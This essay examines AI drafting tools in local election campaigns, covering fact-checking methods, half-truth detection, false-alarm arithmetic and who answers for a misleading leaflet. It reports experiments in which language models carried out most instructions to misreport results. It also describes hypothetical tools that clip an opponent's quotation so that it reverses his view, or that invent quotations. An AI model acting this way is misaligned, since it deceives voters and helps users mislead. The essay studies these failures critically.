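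Such a warning would add little to the challenger's leaflet, because readers already expect a signed leaflet to be one-sided. The warning is more necessary on a chatbot. In a second set of experiments that Stanford University describes, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and a colleague gave all participants the same argument against their own view, and participants were more receptive when they thought it came from AI. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. If the challenger put a chatbot on the website of the "Alder City Safety Forum", visitors might well think it was neutral. A notice at the top could say that the challenger's campaign runs the chatbot and that it gives only the campaign's side.

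## What a factual check of a draft can catch

A campaign can put a notice on its chatbot warning visitors to be careful, but this doesn't change what the chatbot writes. The campaign can also check the text itself. The usual method is a claim-level check, which splits a text into factual claims and compares each one with sources. A good check will catch a wrong burglary figure or an invented quotation. It is much less effective against messages that mislead without stating anything false, and most of the Alder City leaflet's problems are of that kind.

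### From a paragraph to a set of verdicts

Suppose the drafting tool gives the challenger this paragraph: "Burglary is out of control. It has risen by a third since 2021, and the mayor's plan to cut night patrols will make it worse." A claim-level check would go through six steps.

1. Split the text into claims. The second sentence makes three: burglary has risen by a third, the mayor plans to cut night patrols, and the cut will lead to more burglary.
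2. Restore missing context. A search for "it has risen by a third" would find nothing useful, so the claim becomes "Police-recorded burglaries in Alder City rose by about a third between 2021 and 2025".
3. Separate facts from opinions and predictions. "Out of control" is an opinion, and no record can yet show what a cut in patrols would do.
4. Retrieve sources, such as the police figures, the city budget and a recording of Lind's remarks about patrols.
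5. Give each factual claim a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". The rise was 32%, so the first claim is close enough. Lind called cutting patrols a mistake, so the second is false unless the budget shows otherwise.
6. Match any quotations against the original record. This means checking the words, the speaker, and what the speaker said just before and after.

Small choices in the early steps can decide the result. The prediction about burglary assumes that the mayor plans to cut patrols, so a checker that discards the whole clause as a prediction will never check whether that plan exists. *ContextClaim* (2026) proposes retrieving background information before deciding whether a statement is checkable, which might help in such cases.

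It's also hard to say how much context to restore. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) suggests that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false, or the reverse. That rule makes sense for literal claims, but draft B passes it, because "Burglaries up 32% since 2021" is still true when the 2019 figure is added.

A checker can find the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) followed 293 claims through a checker that used a small language model. One claim was that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The checker found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" as its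 verdict. An automatic rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no passage to back "supported".

When the researchers supplied small collections that contained the right evidence, the simplest version of the checker wrongly labeled 34 claims as lacking evidence. In 33 of those cases, the model had been given all the evidence it needed. With realistic collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the model run extra searches didn't recover the loss.

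### Accuracy on political claims

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A model gets a high F1 for a rating if it finds most of the claims that deserve the rating and rarely gives it to other claims.

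Standard models working from memory averaged about 0.1 to 0.3 across the six ratings, and models designed for step-by-step reasoning did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but made the Gemini models worse. GPT-4o got the best score, 0.90, when the researchers gave it summaries of PolitiFact's articles.

The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to pick out the right summary and repeat its rating. Web search offered a similar shortcut, since 46% of the search-enabled GPT-4o's answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. While the challenger's leaflet is still a draft, there is no article about it for a model to find.

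Tests on PolitiFact's claims also leave out the step of choosing which statements to check. As *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) points out, journalists have already made that choice, which makes the task much simpler.

More recent models catch most false claims but also reject many true ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings with PolitiFact's on about 2,200 claims. The model identified 91% of the claims PolitiFact rated false or mostly false, but only 66% of those it rated true or mostly true. The second figure is less certain because it is based on only 201 claims.

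*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a checker that combined GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the web. Compared with experts' verdicts on about 300 claims from AI answers about the news, the checker averaged an F1 of 0.69 and was too quick to call claims false. Today's best models are newer than any of these and probably do better.

### How far human checkers agree

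A machine's score against human verdicts means little unless the humans agree with each other. In the *NewsBench* tests, experts who independently judged the same claims had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They mostly agreed about the evidence but differed over how strictly to judge the claims. One claim was that most states openly regard the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could read the same speeches and disagree about whether they show that "most" states hold this view.

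A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of the AI's apparent errors, which were claims that it had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was either right or had found a real ambiguity.

Professional fact-checkers get more consistent verdicts by working in teams. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) explains that PolitiFact's editors and reporters settle each rating by consensus and that FactCheck.org has four people review each statement. Both methods are too slow for the volume of claims online.

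*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at Twitter posts that had attracted more than one fact-check. On average, 83.1% of volunteers' notes on a post agreed with the majority verdict. Among replies that linked to professional fact-checks, the figure was 97.9%, though several replies may have linked to the same article.

The machine ratings of persuasive AI in the previous section raise the same question. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the claims and score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. To validate its work, they chose 198 of the AI's messages, covering a wide range of accuracy and numbers of claims, and hired two professional fact-checkers to go through them. The fact-checkers' average accuracy score for each message had a correlation of 0.84 with the machine's, and the correlation for the number of claims was 0.87.

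Those are strong correlations, but they describe whole messages. A machine could get two claims in a message wrong in opposite directions and still have the right average. Correlation also ignores a constant error, so a machine that rated everything 20 points too low could still have a correlation of 1. All 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o. The validation is good evidence that the machine can rank messages from less to more accurate, but weaker evidence that a campaign could trust its rating of a particular sentence.

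### Recent events, disputed figures and poor sources

Campaigns often write about last week's news, for which a checker has the least evidence. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 88.1% of questions about emerging news correctly, and the best answered about 95% correctly. Those questions had clear answers, so campaign claims would probably be harder to check. Models can also be too cautious. The error analysis in *LiveFact* (2026), a test built on changing news, found that GPT-5.2 often declined to give a verdict on a fake story even though the evidence supplied contradicted it.

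Some statistics conflict because they measure different things. The Alder City police recorded 330 burglaries in 2025, but if many victims never called them, a survey of residents might give an estimate of 500. If a draft used the survey figure without naming its source, a checker that compared it with police records would call it false. The checker should instead add "according to a survey" and check whether the survey was reliable.

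Local claims often have few sources. Hundreds of journalists may write about a presidential debate, while Alder City might have one newspaper and a council that publishes its minutes three months late. A verdict of "not enough evidence" on a local claim could therefore mean only that nobody has put the relevant document online.

Good sources don't guarantee accurate claims either. Of the four models Wilde and colleagues compared, Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources, which averaged 81.5 out of 100 for quality. But only 59% of its answers were free of false claims, compared with 91% for GPT-5.5, whose sources averaged 74.3. The checker that produced these figures uses GPT models itself, which may have favoured GPT-5.5. Even so, seeing that a claim cites a reputable source is a poor substitute for reading the source.

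### The Alder City drafts under the check

| Draft | What the checker extracts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A: victim's story, all three figures | Three police figures and an account of one burglary | Figures supported; the account needs a police report or the victim's confirmation |
| B: "up 32% since 2021" | Recorded burglaries rose 32% between 2021 and 2025 | Supported |
| C: "Will your home be next?" | Nothing | No verdict |
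| D: "We could cut night patrols" | Lind said these words | Supported, unless the checker retrieves the rest of the sentence |

Draft A, the fairest of the four, is the only one a fact-checker is likely to query, because it makes the most claims and one of them depends on a private event. A campaign that wanted to pass the check easily would learn to state fewer facts and ask more questions.

The result for draft B depends on which verdicts the checker can give. A checker limited to "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence" has to pass it. PolitiFact reserves its True rating for accurate statements with nothing significant missing, so a journalist using that scale might well rate draft B Half True.

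Draft C contains no claim for a checker to look up. A checker could turn its question into the claim it hints at, such as "Your home is likely to have a burglary soon", and compare that with the real risk of about 1 in 150. But that means guessing what the writer meant, and the rules for extracting claims in *NewsBench* forbid adding anything to the original meaning. Those rules stop a checker from refuting things nobody said, but they also leave insinuations unchecked.

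For draft D, the checker has to find where Lind said the words, read the whole answer, and judge whether the shortened version still expresses the same view. This requires the original recording or transcript. If the checker finds the five words in another campaign's press release that had already cut the sentence, the quotation will match and the checker won't see what was removed.

### Methods for finding half-truths

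Campaign ads contain many statements like draft B's. *Half-truths fill the air* (Adair, 2012) reports that 32% of PolitiFact's ratings of ads were Half True, compared with 22% of its national ratings overall. A checker that looks only for falsehoods will miss much of what is wrong with political advertising.

Researchers have tried for several years to build checkers that detect selective evidence. Much of the work uses AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations, in which one of the four possible verdicts is "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking". Results for that verdict have been dismal:

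- *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports an F1 near zero for every version of its checker, partly because fewer than 7% of the training examples carried the label.
- In the second competition based on the collection, no system scored above 0.1 on this verdict or on "not enough evidence", according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026).
- *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports scores below 0.18 for every model tested.
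- Systems in a 2026 competition on claims that combine images and text also scored close to zero, as *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes.

The label is part of the problem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* notes that it mixes two different judgements, conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. Evidence conflicts when, for example, good studies disagree about a drug, but the facts that a cherry-picked claim leaves out needn't conflict with the ones it mentions. Draft B cherry-picks from the police figures for 2019, 2021 and 2025, even though those figures are consistent with each other.

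Models do much better when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models the evidence for 150 claims that AVeriTeC labels as conflicting, along with detailed instructions and three examples of the right verdict. The models still picked one side on 21% to 48% of the claims. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models, given both parts, returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

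When Xu asked the models separately whether the evidence had two sides, two of them recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier picked one side. A campaign's checker could therefore ask that question separately before asking for a verdict. The error rates depend on AVeriTeC's "conflicting" labels, which nobody has independently confirmed.

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) presents TRACER, the method closest to what draft B needs. After an ordinary checker has examined a claim, TRACER looks for relevant facts that the claim leaves out. It then infers the conclusion the claim is meant to support, works out what else would have to be true for that conclusion to hold, and tests whether any of the omitted facts undermine it.

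In their example, a politician cites a 50-year low in unemployment as evidence that the government's policies are working. The figure is correct, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and many discouraged people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. TRACER changes the verdict from True to Half-True. With draft B, it would have to infer the conclusion "burglary is unusually high", identify the assumption that burglary was lower in earlier years, and find the figure of 400 burglaries for 2019.

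Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,000 claims from PolitiFact. Adding it to an existing checker raised the share of half-truths found from 38% to 67%. About 45% of the claims the checker labelled half-true belonged in another category, roughly the same share as before. The F1 score for half-truths, which reflects both missed half-truths and wrong labels, rose from 44.4 to 60.5 out of 100.

That is real progress, and it came with models that are now very old. But the omitted facts in this test came from PolitiFact's articles, so a journalist had already worked out what was missing and found it. TRACER only had to identify which of those facts mattered. For a new leaflet, someone has to find the 2019 figure before TRACER can assess whether it matters.

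*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a more specific method, a rule that compares pieces of evidence two at a time and flags possible cherry-picking when the same cause seems to have opposite effects. In its example, mass testing for a disease helps to trace infections but also keeps people away from work unnecessarily. Almost every policy has a benefit and a drawback, so the rule would flag a good deal of honest evidence.

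*Beware of deception* (2023) flags the claim and also rewrites it to include what it left out. A drafting tool could do the same by offering "Burglaries up 32% since 2021, but still below 2019". Campaign workers on a deadline may find that more useful than a warning.

### Why "what else should the reader know?" has no complete answer

Suppose the challenger accepts the rewrite. A careful reader might want to know that 2021 was a pandemic year, whether neighbouring cities saw the same rise, and whether victims have become more likely to call the police. Each answer would raise further questions, and a leaflet that addressed them all would become a report on crime. Readers draw different conclusions, and any fact that bears on one of those conclusions can matter.

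People's political views affect which facts they think a draft is missing. Someone who thinks patrols prevent burglary will want the patrol numbers, while someone who blames poverty will ask about unemployment. A checker that asks for only one of these takes a side in the argument between the candidates. Some of the most relevant facts may not exist, such as a count of the burglaries that patrols interrupted.

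A checker can do better with narrower questions:

- If the draft describes a change, would another starting year from the same records give a different impression?
- If it describes a threat, how likely is that threat for one reader?
- If it quotes someone, what did they say immediately before and after?
- If it tells one person's story, how typical is the story?

These questions usually have answers, and together they would catch drafts B, C and D, as well as an atypical story in draft A. They won't catch everything. For example, none of them would reveal that a new tram line will double local taxes. But a short list that software applies every time is more useful than an open question that it answers differently on each run.

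### The arithmetic of checking at scale

Checking one leaflet is easy, but errors add up across a large campaign. Suppose a campaign produces 20,000 variants with four factual claims in each, and 5% of those 80,000 claims are false. A checker that catches 90% of false claims and clears 95% of true ones would miss 400 false claims and wrongly flag 3,800 true ones.

- There are 4,000 false claims. The checker catches 3,600 and misses 400.
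- There are 76,000 true claims. The checker clears 72,200 and wrongly flags 3,800.
- The checker has flagged 7,400 claims, and 3,800 of them, or 51%, are true.

About half the flags are wrong because true claims are far more common than false ones. A small error rate on 76,000 true claims produces more flags than a high success rate on 4,000 false ones. The next table shows, for the same checker, how much the share of wrong flags depends on the share of false claims.

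| False claims among the 80,000 | Caught | Missed | True claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 80 | 3,960 | 85% |
| 5% | 3,600 | 400 | 3,800 | 51% |
| 30% | 21,600 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 11% |

The first and last rows are both realistic. When Wilde and colleagues had four models answer questions about the news, their checker marked between 0.85% and 4.3% of the models' claims as false. The AI that researchers had tuned to be as persuasive as possible got about 30% of its claims wrong. The more accurate a campaign's drafts are, the larger the share of its checker's warnings that will be false alarms, and staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore all warnings.

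The assumed 5% rate of false alarms is probably too high for routine claims, since the *NewsBench* checker flagged only 0.85% to 4.3% in total, including any it flagged correctly. The assumed rate is far too low for contentious claims. GPT-5.4 failed to clear 34% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and at that rate a checker would wrongly flag about 26,000 of the 76,000.

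Someone still has to review the flags. At five minutes each, 7,400 flags would take one person more than 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks, which is more time than any campaign has left in October.

Variants of a leaflet tend to repeat the same claims. If the 80,000 claims are 200 different claims that each appear 400 times, the checker needs to examine only 200. It would flag around 19 of them, which a person could review in under two hours. The checker would probably still miss one false claim, which would go out in 400 leaflets, so the number of false statements reaching voters would be about the same as before. But 200 claims are few enough to check by hand, and a campaign should have a person check them all.

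A factual check works much less well for live conversations, because the model writes a new answer each time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recorded about 37 factual claims per conversation. At that rate, a chatbot would make 80,000 claims in roughly 2,200 conversations.

### Before drafting, during drafting and before publication

A campaign can start by giving the tool a set of approved sources and telling it to use only those. This prevents most invented figures, and it suits live conversations, where nobody can approve each sentence before the voter sees it. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, models scored high at rating claims when they were given curated summaries. This suggests that models use reliable material well, though writing leaflets is a different task.

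Approved sources do not prevent the selective use of facts. If the approved file contains only the burglary figures for 2021 and 2025, every draft about the trend will resemble draft B, and a later check against the same file will find no errors.

A tool that checks a message during drafting has the brief, which gives it an advantage over any later check. The challenger's brief included the 2019 figure and Lind's full sentence. Software could list the facts in the brief that a draft leaves out, so the checker would only have to consider which of them would change a reader's mind. This would catch both B and D without a web search. It fails if the user keeps awkward facts out of the brief. A model that checks its own draft may also repeat the mistake it made while writing, so a different model or a person should do the checking.

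The last chance to check a draft comes just before publication, when the text, headline and photographs are in one place. Only this check covers changes that people made after the tool had finished. For example, a designer might cut Lind's sentence to fit the layout after the earlier checks had passed the full version. The final check is well worth the time for a printed leaflet, but it is impossible for a chatbot, so the campaign has to rely on approved sources and on reading a sample of conversations afterwards.

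### Who picks the sources, and whether partisans accept the verdicts

Whoever picks the sources strongly influences the verdicts. A campaign that picks its own can leave out whatever hurts it. If the company behind the tool picks them, the other party may suspect bias and have some evidence for it. DeVerna and colleagues found that search-enabled GPT models mostly cited highly rated sources but leaned towards those popular with Democrats, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. The pattern could reflect bias in the models, or just the political leanings of people who share reliable news.

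In He, Horne and Nevo (2026), *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines before and after asking a chatbot about them. One chatbot could search only left-leaning outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect that side's principles. Both also had to consult professional fact-checkers where possible, which may explain why both were fairly accurate. The left-leaning chatbot correctly judged 88% to 91% of headlines and the right-leaning one 80% to 91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headline was true.

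People accepted verdicts on headlines from the other side's chatbot almost as readily as from their own. On a five-point scale, trust in true headlines rose by about one point when a chatbot correctly confirmed them, and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8 points when it correctly rejected them. Political distance from the chatbot mattered slightly, mainly when it confirmed true headlines that favoured the opposing party.

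People also believed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by about one point when a chatbot called it false, as much as it rose after a correct verdict. A checker that rejects too many true claims could therefore seriously mislead voters who see its verdicts. Partisans' willingness to accept a verdict is not evidence that it is correct.

People preferred a checker from their own side when given the choice. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Campaigns will probably do the same when they buy a checking tool. The readers in the experiments also had little at stake, while a campaign manager who learns that the best line in a leaflet is misleading has much more reason to argue with the checker.

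The two sides could agree in advance on sources for many local claims. Neither candidate in Alder City is likely to dispute the police's count of recorded burglaries or a recording of Lind's own words. If they disagree about a source, as they might about a survey, the leaflet can name it and let readers decide how far to trust it.

Showing the evidence along with the verdict also helps. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites research in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, while passages from the sources were a safer aid. If a checker shows the challenger the police figures for 2019, 2021 and 2025 beside draft B's headline, the challenger can see the problem without trusting the checker.

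## Who is responsible for a manipulative message

A checker can show the challenger that draft B leaves out the 2019 figure, but someone still has to decide whether to print the draft. If the leaflet misleads people, the challenger may blame the drafting tool. The firm that sold the tool may point to terms of use that tell customers to check everything, and the developer may say it knew nothing about the campaign in Alder City.

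### Who asserts the leaflet

To assert something is to present it as true and answer for it. Ludwig explains in *Proxy Assertion* that speakers commit themselves to what they assert and permit their audience to rely on it, so the audience can hold them to account if the speakers didn't believe it.

Each candidate asserts only the text they publish, and drafting a message is not the same as asserting it. When the tool returned its four drafts, nobody had yet told the voters of Alder City anything, and the challenger could still have deleted all four. Lind's campaign may be using the same model that afternoon to write that burglary has fallen. If drafting a claim meant asserting it, the model would constantly be contradicting itself.

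In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) also deny that language models can assert, but for a different reason. They argue that a speaker must be open to sanctions from the people it deals with. Voters can turn against the challenger, and Lind can demand an apology, but neither can sanction a model.

A chatbot that talks to voters on the challenger's website is more like a spokesperson. Ludwig argues that what an authorised spokesperson says commits the person they speak for. If Richard Nixon's spokesman passed on a statement that Nixon knew was false, it was Nixon who lied.

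The arrangement works only if the audience knows whom the spokesperson represents. A chatbot that carries the challenger's name commits the challenger to what it tells visitors. When the same chatbot runs on the "Alder City Safety Forum" website, it persuades visitors who can't see who, if anyone, is committed to its claims, and that is a good reason to object to it.

Ludwig also lets people disavow remarks that went beyond their instructions, or details they never had in mind. The Trump administration, for instance, didn't have to stand by Sean Spicer's 2017 claim that even Hitler hadn't used chemical weapons. The challenger might likewise say of draft D, "I asked for a strong leaflet, not for those five words." That could excuse a chatbot's unexpected remark if the challenger corrected it promptly, since Ludwig thinks silence often counts as endorsement once the person knows what was said.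 But the challenger had the printed leaflet's exact words before any voter did, so the excuse fails there. A challenger who didn't read those words still asserted them, much as people who sign a contract without reading it are still bound by it.

### Pens, speechwriters, agencies and lawyers

Toolmakers often compare their products with pens. In December 2025 the US consumer protection agency, the FTC, set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company it had accused of letting subscribers generate fake reviews with its AI writing tool. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the FTC this time treated an AI writing assistant like pencils, paper or printers.

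The comparison to a pencil suits a user who dictates every word, but it works much less well when the tool supplies the content, which a pencil can't do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, describe Rytr's product as turning vague guidance into specific false claims.

A speechwriter is a closer comparison for an AI drafting tool, because the candidate supplies the views and the writer finds the words. We hold the candidate responsible for the speech, whoever wrote it. But a speechwriter knows the local community, can refuse to write a smear, and may never work again if the smear becomes a scandal. A drafting tool has no career to lose and refuses only what its makers have trained or instructed it to refuse.

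The firm that sells the tool resembles an advertising agency, since both sell campaigns a way to win people over. An agency that invents a misleading slogan shares the blame with the client who runs it. But people at an agency read each advertisement before it goes out, while a software firm with 5,000 subscribers may never see any of the leaflets they make with its tool.

A tool that writes one-sided leaflets from a user's brief can fairly be compared to a lawyer, who argues one side without having to believe it and can usually rely on what a client says. But lawyers also owe duties to the court, such as not presenting evidence they know to be false, and they can lose their licence for breaking them. A drafting tool follows no comparable rules to protect voters unless its makers build them in.

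### What responsibility requires

People are normally responsible for a harm if they contributed to it, knew or should have known what they were doing, and had enough control to prevent it. Intention makes the fault worse, but people also answer for carelessness. (Whether manipulation itself needs an intention is a separate dispute.)

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
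| User | Orders, approves and publishes the leaflet | Knows the town and can read the draft | Can change or drop any sentence | Wants votes, and may or may not want to mislead |
| Drafting tool | Produces the wording | Has the brief, and sometimes web search | Can object, if its makers have set it up to | Disputed |
| Campaign-product firm | Supplies templates and standing instructions | Knows what campaigns use the product for, but rarely sees a particular leaflet | Can add checks or drop a customer | Wants sales |
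| Developer | Trains the model | Can measure how often the model makes each kind of mistake | Can change the model for every user at once | Wants a useful, widely used model |

The user meets the conditions most fully, and so usually deserves most of the blame. The tool helps cause the wording, but blaming it achieves nothing, so its failures matter morally as evidence about the people who built it. Those people know different things from the user. A developer can know that its model cuts quotations badly in one of every thousand drafts, but it won't know that draft D misquotes Lind.

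### Four versions of the leaflet

The table lists what each party could reasonably have done in four versions of the Alder City case.

| What happened | User | Drafting tool | Firm and developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the clipped quotation | Print Lind's full sentence, or drop it | Point out that the cut reverses Lind's view, and decline to make it | Train and instruct the tool to do this |
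| The user asks for "something stronger" and the tool clips the quotation | Compare the draft with the brief | Sharpen the headline and leave the quotation alone | Test what "stronger" produces, and show each shortened quotation beside the original |
| The tool invents a quotation and the user doesn't check | Ask for the source and read it | Leave a gap marked "quotation needed" | Train the model not to invent quotations, and block any that lack a source |
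| The user supplies false figures that the tool can't verify | Check them against police records | Ask where they came from | Remind users to check their own figures |

In the ordered version, the user meant to deceive people and is plainly at fault. The tool made very little difference, since anyone can type five words. Its makers still deserve some blame if the tool was given Lind's whole sentence and made the cut without objecting, because a decent assistant would have refused. If the user pasted in only the five words, nothing in the input showed that anything was missing, so the makers did nothing wrong.

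When the user asks only for "something stronger", responsibility depends heavily on what the user does next. A user who spots the missing clause and prints the leaflet anyway is about as bad as one who ordered the cut, because they chose to use what the software suggested. A user who misses the change is careless, and the volunteer who never opened the file is more careless still, because reading a leaflet takes about a minute. The firm and the developer bear a much larger share of the responsibility here than when the user orders the cut, because nobody asked for a distortion, the tool had the full sentence, and "make it stronger" must be one of the most common requests a campaign product receives.

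Suppose the tool invents a line for Lind, such as "People worry too much about burglary." The user didn't intend to lie, but attributing a quotation to an opponent without checking it is serious negligence. How much blame the firm shares depends partly on what it promised. If it advertised "verified quotations", the user had some reason to trust them, and the firm bears most of the blame. A clear warning beside each unsourced quotation would shift much of the blame back to the user. A sentence deep in the terms of service wouldn't, because the firm knows hardly anyone reads them.

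Suppose a user tells the tool that an unpublished police report counted 430 burglaries in 2025, when the true number was 330, and the tool correctly calculates a 72% rise since 2021. A user who made the number up was merely using the tool to write down a lie, while one who misread the report was careless. The tool's makers are not at fault in either case, since a tool that refused every figure it couldn't verify would be useless to a campaign with genuine local information.

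The error might also have been in the police report. In that case, nobody in the campaign may be to blame, but the challenger is still responsible for publishing a correction, because readers relied on the challenger's word.

### Honesty when people delegate to AI

The request for "something stronger" gives the user an opportunity to benefit from dishonesty without asking for it. Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments to test how people use that opportunity. In the basic task, people privately rolled a die ten times and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

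About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

- When they had to specify which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the machine, about 50% were.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were.

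The results were very similar in a second experiment, among people who chose to delegate when they could have reported the rolls themselves.

A campaign worker who asks for the hardest-hitting leaflet is doing something like turning the dial towards profit in the experiments. But campaigns give instructions in words, and written instructions led to much less cheating than the dial did. Only about a quarter of participants said they had asked for cheating, and in the die task there was no evidence that they asked machines for it more than they asked people. In a similar task about tax, participants wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income on average and a human agent to declare 85%.

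Human agents and language models differed far more in how often they complied than in the instructions they received. The human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A speechwriter's conscience therefore gives voters some protection, which they may lose when a campaign switches to a language model.

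Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave quite differently. The experiments also had stakes of a few cents and no opponent looking for mistakes, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to campaigns. The finding about vague goals seems more likely to hold, because it concerns people rather than models.

The researchers also tested warnings in the models' instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about honesty. For a drafting tool, "never shorten a quotation in a way that changes its meaning" would probably work better than "be honest". Firms may not want to add such a rule, since participants who could choose an agent by its record preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

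A vague request is still not a good excuse. A user who keeps a request vague to avoid knowing how the tool will fulfill it is responsible for not knowing.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued this about machines that learn. In one of his examples, a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which isn't realistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

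*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. The more autonomous the weapon, the less its designers and commanders control what it does. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's argument that nobody can punish the machine, and that blaming the commander would sometimes mean blaming someone for events beyond their control.

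If draft D is printed as a leaflet, someone is responsible for the cut, even if the user never asked for it, the developer never foresaw it, and the tool can't be blamed. A lift moves without anyone's approval, but a leaflet is printed only when a person sends the draft to the printer, and that person can read it first.

The argument also requires too much foresight. A developer needn't predict this particular cut to be responsible for a model that often makes such cuts. Even Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

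*AI and Moral Responsibility* points out that nobody complained of a responsibility gap when automatic lifts replaced those with human operators. Blame for accidents moved to the manufacturer, the building's owner or a careless passenger. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because those lifts followed fixed instructions, whereas Matthias was worried about machines whose behaviour changes as they learn.

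The responsibility gap is more plausible for a live chatbot or 50,000 personalised leaflets, because no human approves each sentence. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. That may be harsh on a soldier under orders, but it is appropriate for a candidate, who asks for public trust and chooses whether to use the chatbot at all.

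Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy doesn't solve the problem of responsibility. Speech creates obligations to particular people, so whoever was speaking owes something to a voter misled by a chatbot, and the speaker seems to be the chatbot. Löhr would rather broaden the idea of responsibility than deny that chatbots speak. This would be far too convenient for campaigns. A chatbot's apology is no burden to anyone, while the candidate who put the chatbot on the website can contact the voter, correct the claim and switch the chatbot off.

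Some failures are just accidents, so no one is to blame for them. The faulty police report may be one. Löhr attributes this argument about accidents to other critics of the gap.

In practice, people can know who is responsible and do nothing about it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 4,451 American partisans and independents read about deceptive uses of AI by one of the parties. Partisans saw their own party's conduct as a violation of campaign norms, but neither they nor the independents liked the party any less. In a related experiment, reading about such deception raised support for halting AI development from 29% to 38%. The participants only read short descriptions, and a real scandal might hurt a party more. Still, the results suggest that when a campaign deceives people with AI, they may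 blame the technology rather than the party.

Matthias later emphasized power. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### Complicity and shared blame

A firm or developer can be complicit in a user's deception if it knowingly helps. Selling a general writing tool isn't enough, any more than selling paper is. A firm becomes complicit when it keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer repeatedly invents quotations, or when it offers a template with a field for "your opponent's most damaging quote, shortened for impact".

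According to Inside Privacy, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, argued in his dissent from the original Rytr order that the tool had both lawful and unlawful uses, that it wasn't inherently deceptive, and that nobody had alleged Rytr knew of deceptive use. Those points bear on moral blame as well as legal liability. But a company shouldn't be able to protect itself by deliberately avoiding such knowledge, for example by declining to run tests that would show that one draft in ten misquotes someone.

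Helping with a manipulative message is wrong even if the user would otherwise go to a competitor, just as driving a getaway car is wrong even if the robbers have another driver waiting. Toolmakers may also defend helping on the grounds that a user they turn away will go elsewhere. They can be right about that, and a refusal sometimes prevents no harm, but that doesn't justify helping.

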